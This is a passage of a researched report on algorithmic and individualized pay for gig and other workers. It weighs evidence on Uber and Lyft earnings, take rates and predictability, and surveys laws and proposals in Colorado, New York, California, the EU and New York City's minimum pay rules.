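| Seniority | Length of service, on a common scale | If software departs from the scale for particular people |

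Performance bonuses are the hardest to classify, because they always use data about the worker. A published bonus of $50 for every 100 parcels applies equally to everyone, even though fast workers earn more. But if software gives one worker a target of 100 parcels and another a target of 120 because it predicts that the second will try harder, they earn different pay for the same output.

US law forbids employers to pay people less because of traits such as sex or race, whether a manager or a program sets the wage. Paying someone less because she seems desperate for work is not in itself illegal under those laws. The laws also protect only employees, so they don't cover most gig workers.

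A study co-written by Uber's chief economist found that women driving for the company earned about 7 percent less than men, although the pay formula didn't use gender. It attributed the gap to experience, driving speed, and differences in surge pay and idle time. Dubal replies that the company chose a pay structure that produces this result. Both can be right, since a formula that rewards fast driving will pay men more if they drive faster. But a gap produced by applying the same formula to everyone is not evidence that Uber sets pay from each driver's personal data.

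The evidence that Uber tailors pay to individual drivers is indirect. WFDD (2023) reports that two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more. Drivers also told Dubal that people in the same area see different surge amounts. Uber says that small differences in timing and GPS readings can change riders' prices from second to second, and the same might be true of drivers' offers. In a 2021 letter that Dubal quotes, and again in 2024, the company denied that it varies pricing by profiling users.

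### A bonus for drivers likely to quit

Suppose Omar has been logging in less often, and the software predicts that he is about to quit. It offers him $100 if he completes 40 trips this week. Priya drives every day and gets no such offer. If both complete 40 trips at an average of $15, he earns $700 and she earns $600.

This bonus is individualized pay, even though it raises a worker's pay. Omar got the extra $100 because of a prediction about how he would react to low pay. He didn't do more or better work than Priya, and he may well have less seniority. The bonus also isn't surge pay, because Priya was working in the same market. In the monopsony rule, he has a high e and she has a low one.

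A company could reply that the bonus takes nothing from Priya, and that employers have always made counteroffers to people who threaten to leave. This is a fair point if her pay would have been $15 a trip anyway, but a weaker one if the company can keep the ordinary rate low because it knows which workers it has to pay more. An office worker who asks for a raise also knows she is bargaining, whereas Priya may never learn that the bonus exists.

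The company could instead announce that anyone who hasn't driven for 30 days gets $100 for completing 40 trips. The offer would still favor Omar over Priya, but she would know the condition and could decide whether to meet it. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* asks whether a ban should allow digital bonuses if companies offer them consistently to all workers. A published condition would partly meet that standard, but it would reward people for not driving.

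Some bonuses vary between workers. DoorDash says its promotions can depend on how new a worker is, and Uber says it gives drivers "tailored promotions". Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes a driver named Domingo who in some weeks got no bonus offer when his friends did. None of this shows that the companies target bonuses at workers who are likely to quit.

Many Uber drivers believe that the company sends them fewer requests as they get close to a bonus target. Dubal recorded this complaint 28 times between 2020 and 2022. One driver, Domingo, was once a single trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. Uber would save money by slowing requests, but drivers also notice a slow half hour more when $100 depends on it. Uber's dispatch records could show whether waits get longer near the target.

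### Hospitals, offices and payroll software

Pay-setting software has also reached workers with conventional jobs. Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* mentions a hospital staffing app, marketed as "Uber for Hospitals", that assigns tasks to nurses and porters and rates their performance. Hospitals may then use the ratings to determine pay, according to the paper. Amazon pays bonuses to the small companies that deliver its parcels, based partly on scores from cameras in their vans. According to a 2022 White House document, the cameras wrongly penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses.

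In 2019, IBM Japan introduced a "compensation advisor" that used its Watson AI system. A union complained that the company would not say what data the system used, and reported that its members' ratings for that summer's bonuses averaged 63.6 percent, compared with 100 percent for employees overall. Managers could have caused this gap without the software. IBM later agreed to tell the union the 40 categories of data involved, according to Fordham Law News.

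Most employers don't have a single program that decides pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes a chain of connected systems. A time clock or monitoring tool records what a worker does, personnel software combines the records, a rule changes her hours or bonus eligibility, and the payroll system pays her accordingly.

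Software can lower wages at any of these steps without setting them individually. Workers at Yale New Haven Health alleged in a lawsuit that their employer's system deducted meal breaks even when they had worked through them. At $40 an hour, a wrongly deducted half hour costs a nurse $20 per shift. That would be a serious loss, but it would come from a rule applied to everyone rather than an estimate of what each nurse would accept. In Oregon, state employees reached a $15 million settlement over wage errors after the state adopted new payroll software. The Federation's paper acknowledges that surveillance pay may not yet be widespread outside gig work.

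In 2025 Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón published the first systematic attempt to find out how far algorithmic wage discrimination has spread. They reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers and judged that 20 were at high risk of producing it. Five of the 20 made products for customer service, four for health care, one for deliveries and one for manufacturing. The other nine sold tools used across industries. Sixteen of the 20 linked their products to payroll or personnel systems, and most did not show workers the data or logic behind their pay.

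Equitable Growth, the think tank that published the review, distinguishes two functions of such products. Some help set the structure of pay, such as wage bands and bonus tiers, which may change a person's pay only occasionally. Others calculate each worker's pay from their behavior and current conditions, so it can change from day to day.

The review shows that employers can buy this technology and that it can often feed directly into their pay systems, but not how they use it. For example, a call center might buy software that scores the tone of every call and connect it to payroll. Managers could use the scores only for training, pay a published $50 bonus to everyone who averages above 80, or let the software set a different target for each person every week. The product is the same in each case, but only the last is clearly individualized pay.

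Dubal and Negrón write that certain products "very likely" lead to automated wage calculations, and that they "suspect" how customers use others. They include two call-analysis companies, Level AI and Uniphore, in the "very likely" group, but also say that these firms' products are not integrated into pay systems based on performance metrics. Their review names large employers that use tools of this kind, including Intuit and Colgate-Palmolive, but doesn't show that these employers use them to set pay. Researchers would need an employer's settings and payroll records, and a comparison of people doing similar work, to establish that it does.

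### The companies' case for flexible offers

Companies say that flexible offers get customers a ride sooner and give workers more choice. Uber's best argument concerns what the economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl call a wild goose chase. When there are too few drivers, a simple system sends some of them to distant riders. They spend longer driving without a passenger, so they complete fewer trips and earn less. Some then log off, which makes the shortage worse. Better matching and higher prices at busy times can stop this by keeping drivers closer to riders and encouraging more drivers to work.

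Uber says that when Nevada's Covid emergency rules stopped surge pricing in Las Vegas in 2020, thousands of riders were stranded, and the governor eventually made an exemption. The pandemic may also have kept many drivers at home, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of stopping surge pricing.

A driver who sees the destination and pay in advance can refuse a trip that would leave her an hour from home, and Uber says that drivers decline or ignore a significant share of requests. Being able to refuse protects her most when another app has a better offer at that moment. But she has to decide without knowing how long she will wait for the next offer.

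Faster matching, however, mainly requires data on traffic, demand and drivers' locations. It doesn't require an estimate of the lowest pay Omar will accept. Paying Priya more for a ten-minute pickup than Omar for a two-minute one is flexible but not individualized, because Omar would get the same $19.50 if he were where she is.

Personal data could still improve matches. Suppose Omar lives in the north of the city and likes to end his shift with a trip in that direction, so he would accept $13 for one that normally pays $16. Software with this information can send him a northbound rider at the end of the day. The match is just as fast at either price, but at $16 Omar gets $3 more than the least he would accept, while at $13 the company keeps that $3.

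## What algorithmic pay has done to workers' earnings

Critics of algorithmic pay often make four claims together: workers earn less, the platform keeps more, pay is harder to predict, and companies use personal data to offer some workers less than others for the same job. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Drivers' earnings can change in several ways that don't require data about a particular driver. Lena's ride in the previous section cost $25, and a driver on fixed rates got $18.50. If her price rises to $30 and the driver's pay to $19, the driver earns more per trip even though the take rate goes from 26 to 37 percent. If the company pays $13 for half of such trips and $24 for the rest, the average is still $18.50, but drivers can't count on getting that for each trip. If thousands of new drivers sign up, drivers wait longer between trips and earn less per hour, even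 if fares and pay per trip stay the same.

### Hourly pay in the UK

The most detailed evidence comes from the Oxford study by Binns and colleagues. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that uses data-protection law to get gig workers the records companies hold about them. Through the nonprofit, 258 Uber drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. These came from Uber's own systems, so they are more reliable than screenshots or drivers' memories.

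The researchers compared average hourly pay in the years before and after Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in early 2023. They counted working time in two ways. The first includes all the time drivers are logged in and available, which a British employment tribunal had ruled is working time. The second, which Uber uses, includes only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger.

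| Working time | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| From accepting a trip to drop-off | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct the costs of fuel, insurance or repairs. The researchers used the Retail Prices Index, which usually shows higher inflation than the UK's main measure, so the real fall may have been somewhat smaller.

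Most of the fall came from drivers spending more of their time waiting for jobs. The two rows imply that drivers had a job for about 60 percent of their logged-in time before the change and 53 percent after it. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so extra drivers cost it little. But the new pricing may not have caused the extra waiting. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many newcomers, and the study had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers.

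The records covered the whole two years for 114 drivers. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07, though the paper doesn't say whether these figures are adjusted for inflation.

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and these 258 were volunteers. People who sign up with a campaigning organization may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The volunteers were also younger, with 58 percent under 40 compared with 32 percent of all London private-hire drivers.

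### Hourly pay in the United States

Uber introduced upfront offers at different times in different parts of the United States, so researchers can make the comparison that the UK study lacked. In preliminary work, Kala (2026) compared changes in earnings where Uber had switched with changes where it hadn't. Upfront offers lowered drivers' average earnings per trip, but they also shortened waits and lowered passengers' fares. The public abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, so hourly pay could have risen or fallen. For example, a driver who earned 5 percent less per trip but completed 10 percent more trips an hour would earn about 4.5 percent more an hour.

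In a statement quoted in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Uber said it had not observed an effect on earnings in cities that had used upfront fares for more than six months.

Older research helps explain why hourly pay might change less than pay per trip. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023), by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, two of whom worked for Uber, examines fare increases under the company's earlier fixed rates. Hourly earnings rose at first but returned to about their old level within roughly two months, as drivers spent more of their time waiting. After a pay cut, hourly earnings could recover if some drivers left and the rest got more trips. That would take longer if many drivers had car loans and no other job to go to.

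Recent commercial data shows ride-hail drivers' pay rising in dollar terms. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) cites figures from Gridwise, an earnings-tracking app for drivers. In 2025, drivers' hourly pay before expenses rose by 3.6 percent, slightly more than US consumer prices (2.7 percent) but much less than Uber and Lyft fares (9.6 percent). Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) puts average gross pay per trip at $15.78, above the previous peak in 2021. Prices have risen by about a fifth since then, however, so that pay buys less than it did at the 2021 peak. Drivers who install an earnings tracker may also be more experienced than average.

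Expenses make a large difference to earnings. Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023 and calculated a median wage of $5.12 an hour, nearly 30 percent below the federal minimum, after subtracting work expenses and the value of benefits an employee would receive. Subtracting the benefits makes the figure lower than what workers had left after expenses. The sample wasn't random, and Human Rights Watch says the result doesn't apply to other workers. The survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show whether algorithms lowered pay.

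A study summarized by NYU Stern, New York University's business school, looked at a Lyft policy that guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what riders pay. Using data from 47 million rides, it found that the policy benefited drivers, riders and the company. Drivers covered by the policy worked 8.6 to 33.3 percent more hours a week, so a rise in their weekly earnings would not by itself show that they were better paid. The study also reports more trips per hour, which would raise hourly earnings.

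### The platform's share

Binns and colleagues found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its average take rate across UK trips was still 25 percent, but the median was 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber's average take rate per trip can understate its share of total fares. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 out of £50, or 34 percent. In the Oxford data, take rates were likewise higher on more expensive trips. For each hour that drivers spent on trips, the amount Uber kept after paying them rose 38 percent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The paper doesn't mention adjusting these sums for inflation. If they are unadjusted, the real increase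 was probably less than half as large, because UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods.

Uber had already responded to British press reports of high take rates, saying that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The unchanged average supports this, but Uber's response doesn't address the point about expensive trips. Unlike the researchers, Uber also subtracts passenger discounts and outside fees when it calculates the weekly take rate it shows drivers.

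The dispute is sharper in the United States. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated that Uber's share of fares rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024. In June 2026 he reported that it had passed 50 percent in some cities, according to Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026). The 2026 analysis covers about 50,000 trips over nine years, but only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. They got their records from Uber and met Sherman through GigU, an app that analyzes drivers' earnings. With that many trips, the estimates for these three drivers are fairly precise, but the drivers may not be typical of Uber drivers in general.

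Sherman's data also shows that Uber's take rate can rise without drivers' pay falling, before inflation. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports that the three drivers' pay stayed about the same from year to year while fares rose. Inflation made that pay worth less, but most of the change in Uber's share came from charging passengers more.

Uber says it kept 21 percent of the average fare in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the disagreement is about insurance, which Sherman counts as part of the company's share and Uber does not. By Uber's figures, insurance made up 15 percent of the average fare in Texas and 17 percent in Florida. Subtracting those amounts from a take rate of 50 percent leaves 33 to 35 percent. Insurance therefore explains about half of the gap, and the rest could come from differences in which drivers or trips the estimates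 cover.

Other outside estimates are close to Sherman's. The Consumer Reports test in Portland, Oregon, put the two companies' shares at 43 to 49.5 percent, although the very short pickups probably raised those figures. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group at Princeton, analyzed separate Oregon trip data for Consumer Reports and found averages of 44 percent for Uber and 52 percent for Lyft, so short pickups alone probably did not produce the high figures.

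Single receipts are much weaker evidence. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), a brief from a workers' advocacy group, shows a trip for which the passenger paid $72.75 and the driver got $24.82, a take rate of 66 percent. The Oxford records include trips like that and trips on which Uber lost money, so campaigners and companies could each pick a receipt that supports their side.

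### Predictability

Drivers rely on experience to judge when and where pay will be good. To test whether that experience had lost its value, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. The model had more than 60 pieces of information about each trip, including its distance, duration and time of day. Its predictions were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

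The model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022. The model trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing, but the model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024. Pay seems to have broken from its old pattern once and then followed a new one that drivers could in principle learn.

Even the break may be partly an artifact of changes in Uber's data. Uber changed some of its data fields in February 2022, and a model of this kind can fail badly when a field changes its meaning. The old relationships between trips and pay had evidently not disappeared, since data from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 fairly well, with a score of 0.79, and data from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 with a score of 0.83.

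A driver doesn't have 60 variables or other drivers' records, so pay that a computer can predict from pooled data can still feel random to someone deciding whether to work on Friday night. Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 platform workers in Texas and 12 other states and concluded that changing rates make it extremely difficult for them to plan their schedules and manage their earnings.

### Different offers for the same trip

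Gardner's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers in the Same Room* describes the most direct test of individualized pay so far. More Perfect Union had seven drivers in West Hollywood, California, put their phones on a table and compare offers.

Over about 45 minutes, Uber offered the same ride to more than one driver 46 times, and the pay offered differed in 29 cases. The average difference was 12 cents. Over about 15 minutes on Lyft, the pay offered differed for 31 of 32 rides, and the average gap between the highest and lowest offers was $1.54. A driver who completed 100 trips a week and always got the lower offer would lose $12 a week on Uber and $154 on Lyft.

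Small errors in the phones' locations could easily explain a 12-cent gap. They are a less convincing explanation for a gap of $1.54, but the test still doesn't show that Lyft used personal data. If Lyft did, the same drivers should keep getting the lower offers, and their records should differ in some way from the others'. Gardner reports the size of the gaps but not who got the lower amounts. An hour with seven volunteers in one room also provides too little data to reveal a link between offers and something like a driver's acceptance history.

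Larger datasets show a widening gap between drivers' earnings, but this evidence is also ambiguous. In the Oxford study, drivers whose earnings fell after dynamic pricing began had previously earned about as much per hour as those whose earnings rose. There was no clear difference between the groups in hours or experience. Drivers who earned the same or more tended to accept slightly more of their offers.

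Kala's study found that earnings per trip fell more for drivers who rejected fewer offers. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to show the reverse. Accepting more offers can lower a driver's average pay per trip but also reduce her unpaid waiting, so her hourly pay may rise.

Kala interprets the result as a sign that Uber uses drivers' past decisions to learn the lowest pay each will accept, then tailors its offers. This is the strongest statistical evidence for individualized pay, but drivers' choosiness alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a type of trip used to pay everyone $15. Under the new system, Omar and Priya both get offers of $10, $14 and $18 equally often. The offers vary for reasons a researcher can't see. Omar accepts everything and averages $14, while Priya refuses the $10 offers and averages $16. His pay per trip has fallen and hers has risen,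 even though Uber makes them the same offers. Upfront offers make this selection easier because drivers see the amount before they decide.

Records of completed trips can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they leave out the $10 offers that Priya refused. If Uber had learned that she was choosy, it would have stopped sending her those offers.

### Older studies that favor the platforms

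Much of the research that companies can cite in their favor predates upfront offers. *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2016), which used a survey and company records, found that flexible hours were one of the main attractions of driving for Uber. Hall worked for the company. Keith Chen and three coauthors later estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from choosing their hours as they would have from a less flexible arrangement.

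In a Boston experiment described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), Uber offered drivers a version of a taxi lease, in which they paid a fixed weekly amount instead of Uber's usual percentage. For one offer, Uber told drivers they would earn more with the lease if their weekly fares exceeded $508. About 45 percent of drivers accepted a lease, and 85 percent of those gained from it. Many who declined would also have gained, which suggests that they disliked committing to a fixed cost before knowing how much they would work.

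These findings are good evidence that drivers value choosing their own hours. They don't show that drivers benefit from algorithmic pay, because drivers could also choose their hours when Uber paid by the mile and minute. A company could return to fixed rates and still let drivers choose their hours, though it might then have more trouble finding drivers for unpopular trips.

The study of Uber's 7 percent gender gap, described in the previous section, covered more than a million drivers, but they too were paid under the older fixed rates. It therefore can't show whether the gap has changed since Uber introduced upfront offers.

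### Walmart and false pay claims

A company can also underpay workers by not giving them what it promised. In February 2026, Walmart agreed to a $100 million judgment to settle a case brought by the FTC and 11 states over Spark, its delivery service. Spark drivers see an offer that includes base pay and an expected tip before they decide whether to take a delivery.

According to the FTC's complaint, Walmart showed drivers tips without confirming that the customer could pay them, and didn't say that it might split a tip between several drivers. It also cut the pay for some multi-customer trips after removing orders, and often told drivers only after they had finished, or not at all. The FTC also alleged that Walmart withheld bonuses because of conditions it hadn't properly disclosed, and sometimes when drivers had met every condition. Customers had read that all of their tips would go to drivers.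 FTC commissioners Meador and Ferguson wrote in a joint statement that Walmart's staff had listed tips that reached neither the driver nor the customer among the "25 biggest defects affecting Spark".

Up to $79 million of the judgment is for drivers. Walmart had already paid them about $63 million, according to the Illinois Attorney General, and the other $16 million goes into a fund for further claims. The states receive $11 million and the FTC $10 million. Walmart must also run an earnings verification program for drivers for ten years, and it cannot change an offer after making it except in limited circumstances, such as when the customer cancels.

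None of these allegations is about individualized pay. If a driver accepts $18 and receives $12, Walmart has misled her even if every other driver saw the same $18 offer. If Walmart's software offers one driver $18 and another $16 because of their histories, and Walmart pays both in full, it has individualized their pay without making a false promise. The earnings program should detect the first problem but not the second. Lyft's earlier $2.1 million settlement with the FTC concerned exaggerated claims about how much drivers could earn, not individualized pay.

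### What the companies' records could settle

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ride-hailing and delivery. No comparable study from 2026 appears to measure what nurses or warehouse workers earned before and after their employers adopted pay-setting software. Ride-hailing is easier to study because each trip has a price, a distance and a time, and drivers can often get their own records. A nurse's shifts differ in ways that payroll data doesn't capture, such as how ill the patients are.

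Even in ride-hailing, outsiders can't determine whether a driver's acceptance history or other personal data lowers her offers. To find out, an investigator would need every offer the company made, including those drivers refused, along with each driver's location, the expected pickup time and the information the software used. The investigator could then compare offers made at the same moment to drivers equally far from the passenger, and check whether those who usually accept were offered less.

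A more decisive test would be to run the company's software twice on the same trip, changing only the driver's history. If the offer changes, the history affects pay. In its October 2026 orders, the FTC asks companies whether offers depend on what a worker accepted before, but a written answer is easier to get wrong than a test. The investigator would also have to check any scores that feed into the offer, because a formula that leaves out acceptance history might still use a prediction the company calculated from that history of how likely the driver is to accept.

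## Laws and proposals on algorithmic pay

A government can regulate algorithmic pay without first proving that Uber or any other company uses workers' histories to lower their pay offers. It can ban companies from using such data, require them to explain how they set pay, impose a minimum on offers, or help workers bargain over rates.

### Colorado's attempt to limit the data

In May 2026 Colorado's legislature passed *House Bill 26-1210*, a ban on both individualized prices and individualized pay. The bill would have stopped companies from setting a wage with a "price or wage setting algorithm", defined as a program that analyzed surveillance data and was a "substantial factor" in the amount offered. Any influence that was more than minimal or incidental counted as substantial, so a company probably couldn't have avoided the ban by having a manager approve the software's figure.

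Surveillance data meant data that a company observed or inferred about a worker or customer and that related to their personal characteristics, online behavior or biometrics. It included purchased data and data about a group the person belonged to. A driver's record of refusing offers under $13 would almost certainly have qualified.

The bill's definition of a wage included bonuses, commissions and task assignments that directly affect earnings. If software sent Omar three trips an hour and Priya two because of their personal data, paying both $15 a trip would not have been enough to comply. The bill covered independent contractors but not government workers.

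An employer could still have paid people individually using only data directly related to a worker's seniority or to the tasks she was hired for, including her performance and any new business she brought in. To do so, it would have had to tell workers in plain language what data it used and how. Companies with such software would also have had to publish procedures for checking the data and for letting workers challenge it.

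A ride-hailing company might have invoked the bill's exception for performance by arguing that accepting trips is part of a driver's performance, even though her acceptances also reveal the lowest pay she will take. The bill let the attorney general write rules, which could have settled whether acceptances counted as performance.

The bill was also unclear about surge pay. It allowed prices to vary with supply and demand but had no matching exception for wages. A surge based only on riders' requests uses no data about workers, but one that also tracks where drivers are might use such data.

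The House first passed the bill by 39 votes to 24 and the Senate by 19 to 15, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2, 2026.

Polis thought the bill was too broad. He wrote that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", as Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reports. The bill's exceptions for discounts did little to reassure him, because a harmless discount that didn't fit them could still lead to enforcement. He also feared that the bill would cover uses of technology that benefit consumers and workers, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes ‘surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* (2026).

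Supporters replied that the bill already protected discounts. In *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), the privacy group EPIC, which had testified in favor, pointed to the bill's long list of exceptions. Both sides had a point, because student discounts and loyalty offers open to every member would have survived, but the coffee coupon that software sent only to Rosa probably would not have.

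This dispute was mostly about prices. On pay, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had warned that the bill could cover ordinary compensation tools and encourage abusive lawsuits (Richards 2026, *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*). The lawyer Michael Kilgarriff (2026), in *Colorado HB26-1210*, read the bill more narrowly and noted that it did not prohibit wage variation as such. A company could have kept published piece rates or a seniority scale.

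Polis also argued that another new law, Senate Bill 26-189, already dealt with some of the problem. He said it would give workers more transparency when automated tools lead to an unfair wage, and hold companies accountable for uses that violate the state's anti-discrimination act (Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026)). But the vetoed bill would have added something, because telling Priya that software set her pay doesn't raise it, and discrimination law doesn't cover lower pay based on a habit of accepting low offers.

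Democrats promised to bring back some of the vetoed ideas in 2027, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Polis was in his final year as governor, and his successor may be more sympathetic.

### Bills in other states

Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed similar limits, but they disagree about which data should remain legal.

| Bill | What could still affect individual pay | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
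| Colorado HB 26-1210 | Seniority, and data directly related to the job | Vetoed June 2, 2026 |
| New York S. 8872 | Data directly related to the job, and workers' own costs | Sent to the Senate Labor Committee, January 2026 |
| New York S. 9132 | Job requirements, performance, qualifications, labor market conditions and local cost of living | Sent to the Senate Labor Committee, February 2026 |
| California's successor to SB 7 | Cost differences between tasks, and data directly related to the job | Pending in early 2026 |

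The New York State Senate's *S. 8872* (2026) would let an employer pay more to a worker whose costs are higher. Priya could still get $19.50 for Lena's ride because she had to drive ten minutes to the pickup. The Senate's *S. 9132* (2026) lists the inputs that a pay tool may use without falling under the ban. Surge pay would probably be allowed as a response to labor market conditions, but a bonus based on passengers' ratings would not be, because the bill excludes customer reviews from job performance.

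Both New York bills apply to employers, and S. 8872 protects "employees". The bills may therefore not cover drivers whom companies treat as independent contractors, although most of the evidence on algorithmic pay comes from those drivers.

Workers could sue under either bill and recover at least $3,000 per violation, so a lost $100 bonus would be worth suing over. S. 9132 would also require the employer, which holds the records, to prove that a pay difference had only lawful causes.

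An Illinois bill would stop employers from using surveillance data in an automated system to help set an employee's individualized wage. The House sent it back to its Rules Committee on March 27, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Surveillance-Based Wages* (2026).

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. It would have required employers to notify workers before using AI for important decisions about pay, scheduling or firing, and would have let workers appeal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling it "unfocused" and "overly broad". Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* describes a successor bill that would ban algorithmic pay decisions unless the employer can justify any differences in pay for similar work. Under that test, a company could pay more for a trip because the pickup is long,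 but not because the driver is choosier about which trips to accept.

### What companies must disclose in Europe

The European Union's main law on algorithmic pay, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, relies more on disclosure. It covers automated systems that affect earnings, including the price of each assignment. Its rules on these systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

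Under the directive, a platform can't process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while she isn't offering or performing work, or try to predict whether she will join a union. It also can't use her data to infer traits such as ethnic origin, health or migration status. But it can still record which offers she accepts while working, which is the most useful information for estimating her reservation wage.

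A platform that uses that record to set pay must disclose this. Workers are entitled to know the main factors in automated decisions, how much weight each carries, and how their personal data or behavior influences the result. The platform would have to tell Omar how his acceptances affect his offers and how much they count compared with distance and demand, not just that it considers his activity.

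Platforms must provide this information by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Workers can demand an explanation of an individual decision. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment.

Workers can also take their data elsewhere, or have the platform send it directly to a third party. This could make studies like the Oxford analysis of Uber trips much easier, because drivers could pool their records without long disputes over access.

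EU governments had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published draft laws by the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

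The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their labor laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

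Until then, workers can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' personal data in its dynamic pricing system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used someone's data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

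These rights have two weaknesses when applied to pay. A company can argue that a small change in one trip's pay doesn't affect a driver significantly, and each driver sees only her own explanation. Regulators have had more success with suspensions than with pay. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to remove drivers.

### Take rates and payroll records in the United States

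American disclosure rules are narrower. A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Omar would learn that Lena paid $25 and that Uber kept $9 before insurance. He could see that the take rate was unusually high, but not that Priya was offered $19.50, or why. Many states also require pay ranges in job advertisements, but those rules were not written for offers that change from trip to trip.

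The Federation of American Scientists has proposed regulating payroll and timekeeping systems. Its proposal would ban the use of data unrelated to the job and make the software's logs part of the payroll record. For every change to someone's hours, pay or bonus eligibility, the log would show the time, the rule applied and the source of the data. Employers would also have to keep the history of those rules and identify any outside company that supplied a score.

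If a hospital's software wrongly deducts a meal break from a nurse's hours, her payslip shows only the lower total. The log would show that an automatic rule made the deduction, and the hospital would have to notify her and give her an easy way to correct it. If the log were missing, investigators would presume that her reasonable account of her hours was right unless the hospital could disprove it.

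States could require some of this under their existing powers over payroll records. The proposal would expose wrong deductions more easily than unfair pay, since pay can be unfair even when a complete log shows that the employer applied its rule correctly. It would also give investigators the evidence they need to enforce a data ban.

### Minimum pay

A pay floor works without any knowledge of the software. In 2019 New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission began requiring large ride-hailing companies to pay drivers a minimum for each trip. For an ordinary car, the formula was

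minimum pay = (miles × $0.631 + minutes × $0.287)/u

Here u is the utilization rate, the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers. The commission initially set it at 58 percent. The minimum pay for Lena's 10-mile, 20-minute ride would have been $12.05/0.58 = $20.78, so Omar's $16 offer and Priya's $19.50 offer would both have been illegal.

Dividing by u makes companies pay for waiting time, because longer waits lower u and raise the pay required for each trip. But the formula also rewards companies for keeping drivers off the app. If u rises to 65 percent, Lena's trip pays only $18.54. Drivers who stay logged in earn no less per hour, because they complete more trips, but drivers the company locks out earn nothing. Uber and Lyft restricted access at quiet times in 2019 and again in 2024, and the commission limited these lockouts in 2025.

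In late 2023 the city also began enforcing a minimum of $17.96 an hour, before tips, for restaurant delivery workers. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection later reported that average earnings including tips had risen by 64 percent, from $11.72 to $19.26 an hour. The figure doesn't include people who could no longer get onto the apps. Uber Eats and DoorDash added customer fees and moved the tip request to after checkout, which reduced tips.

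Seattle's 2024 rule set minimum pay for the time and distance of each delivery, without directly paying for all the time workers spend waiting. The economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, but the most active drivers completed fewer deliveries and received less in tips, so their monthly earnings didn't change. When anyone can log on, more waiting can cancel out a higher rate per job. New York avoided some of that by making waiting expensive for the companies, but this reduced access to work.

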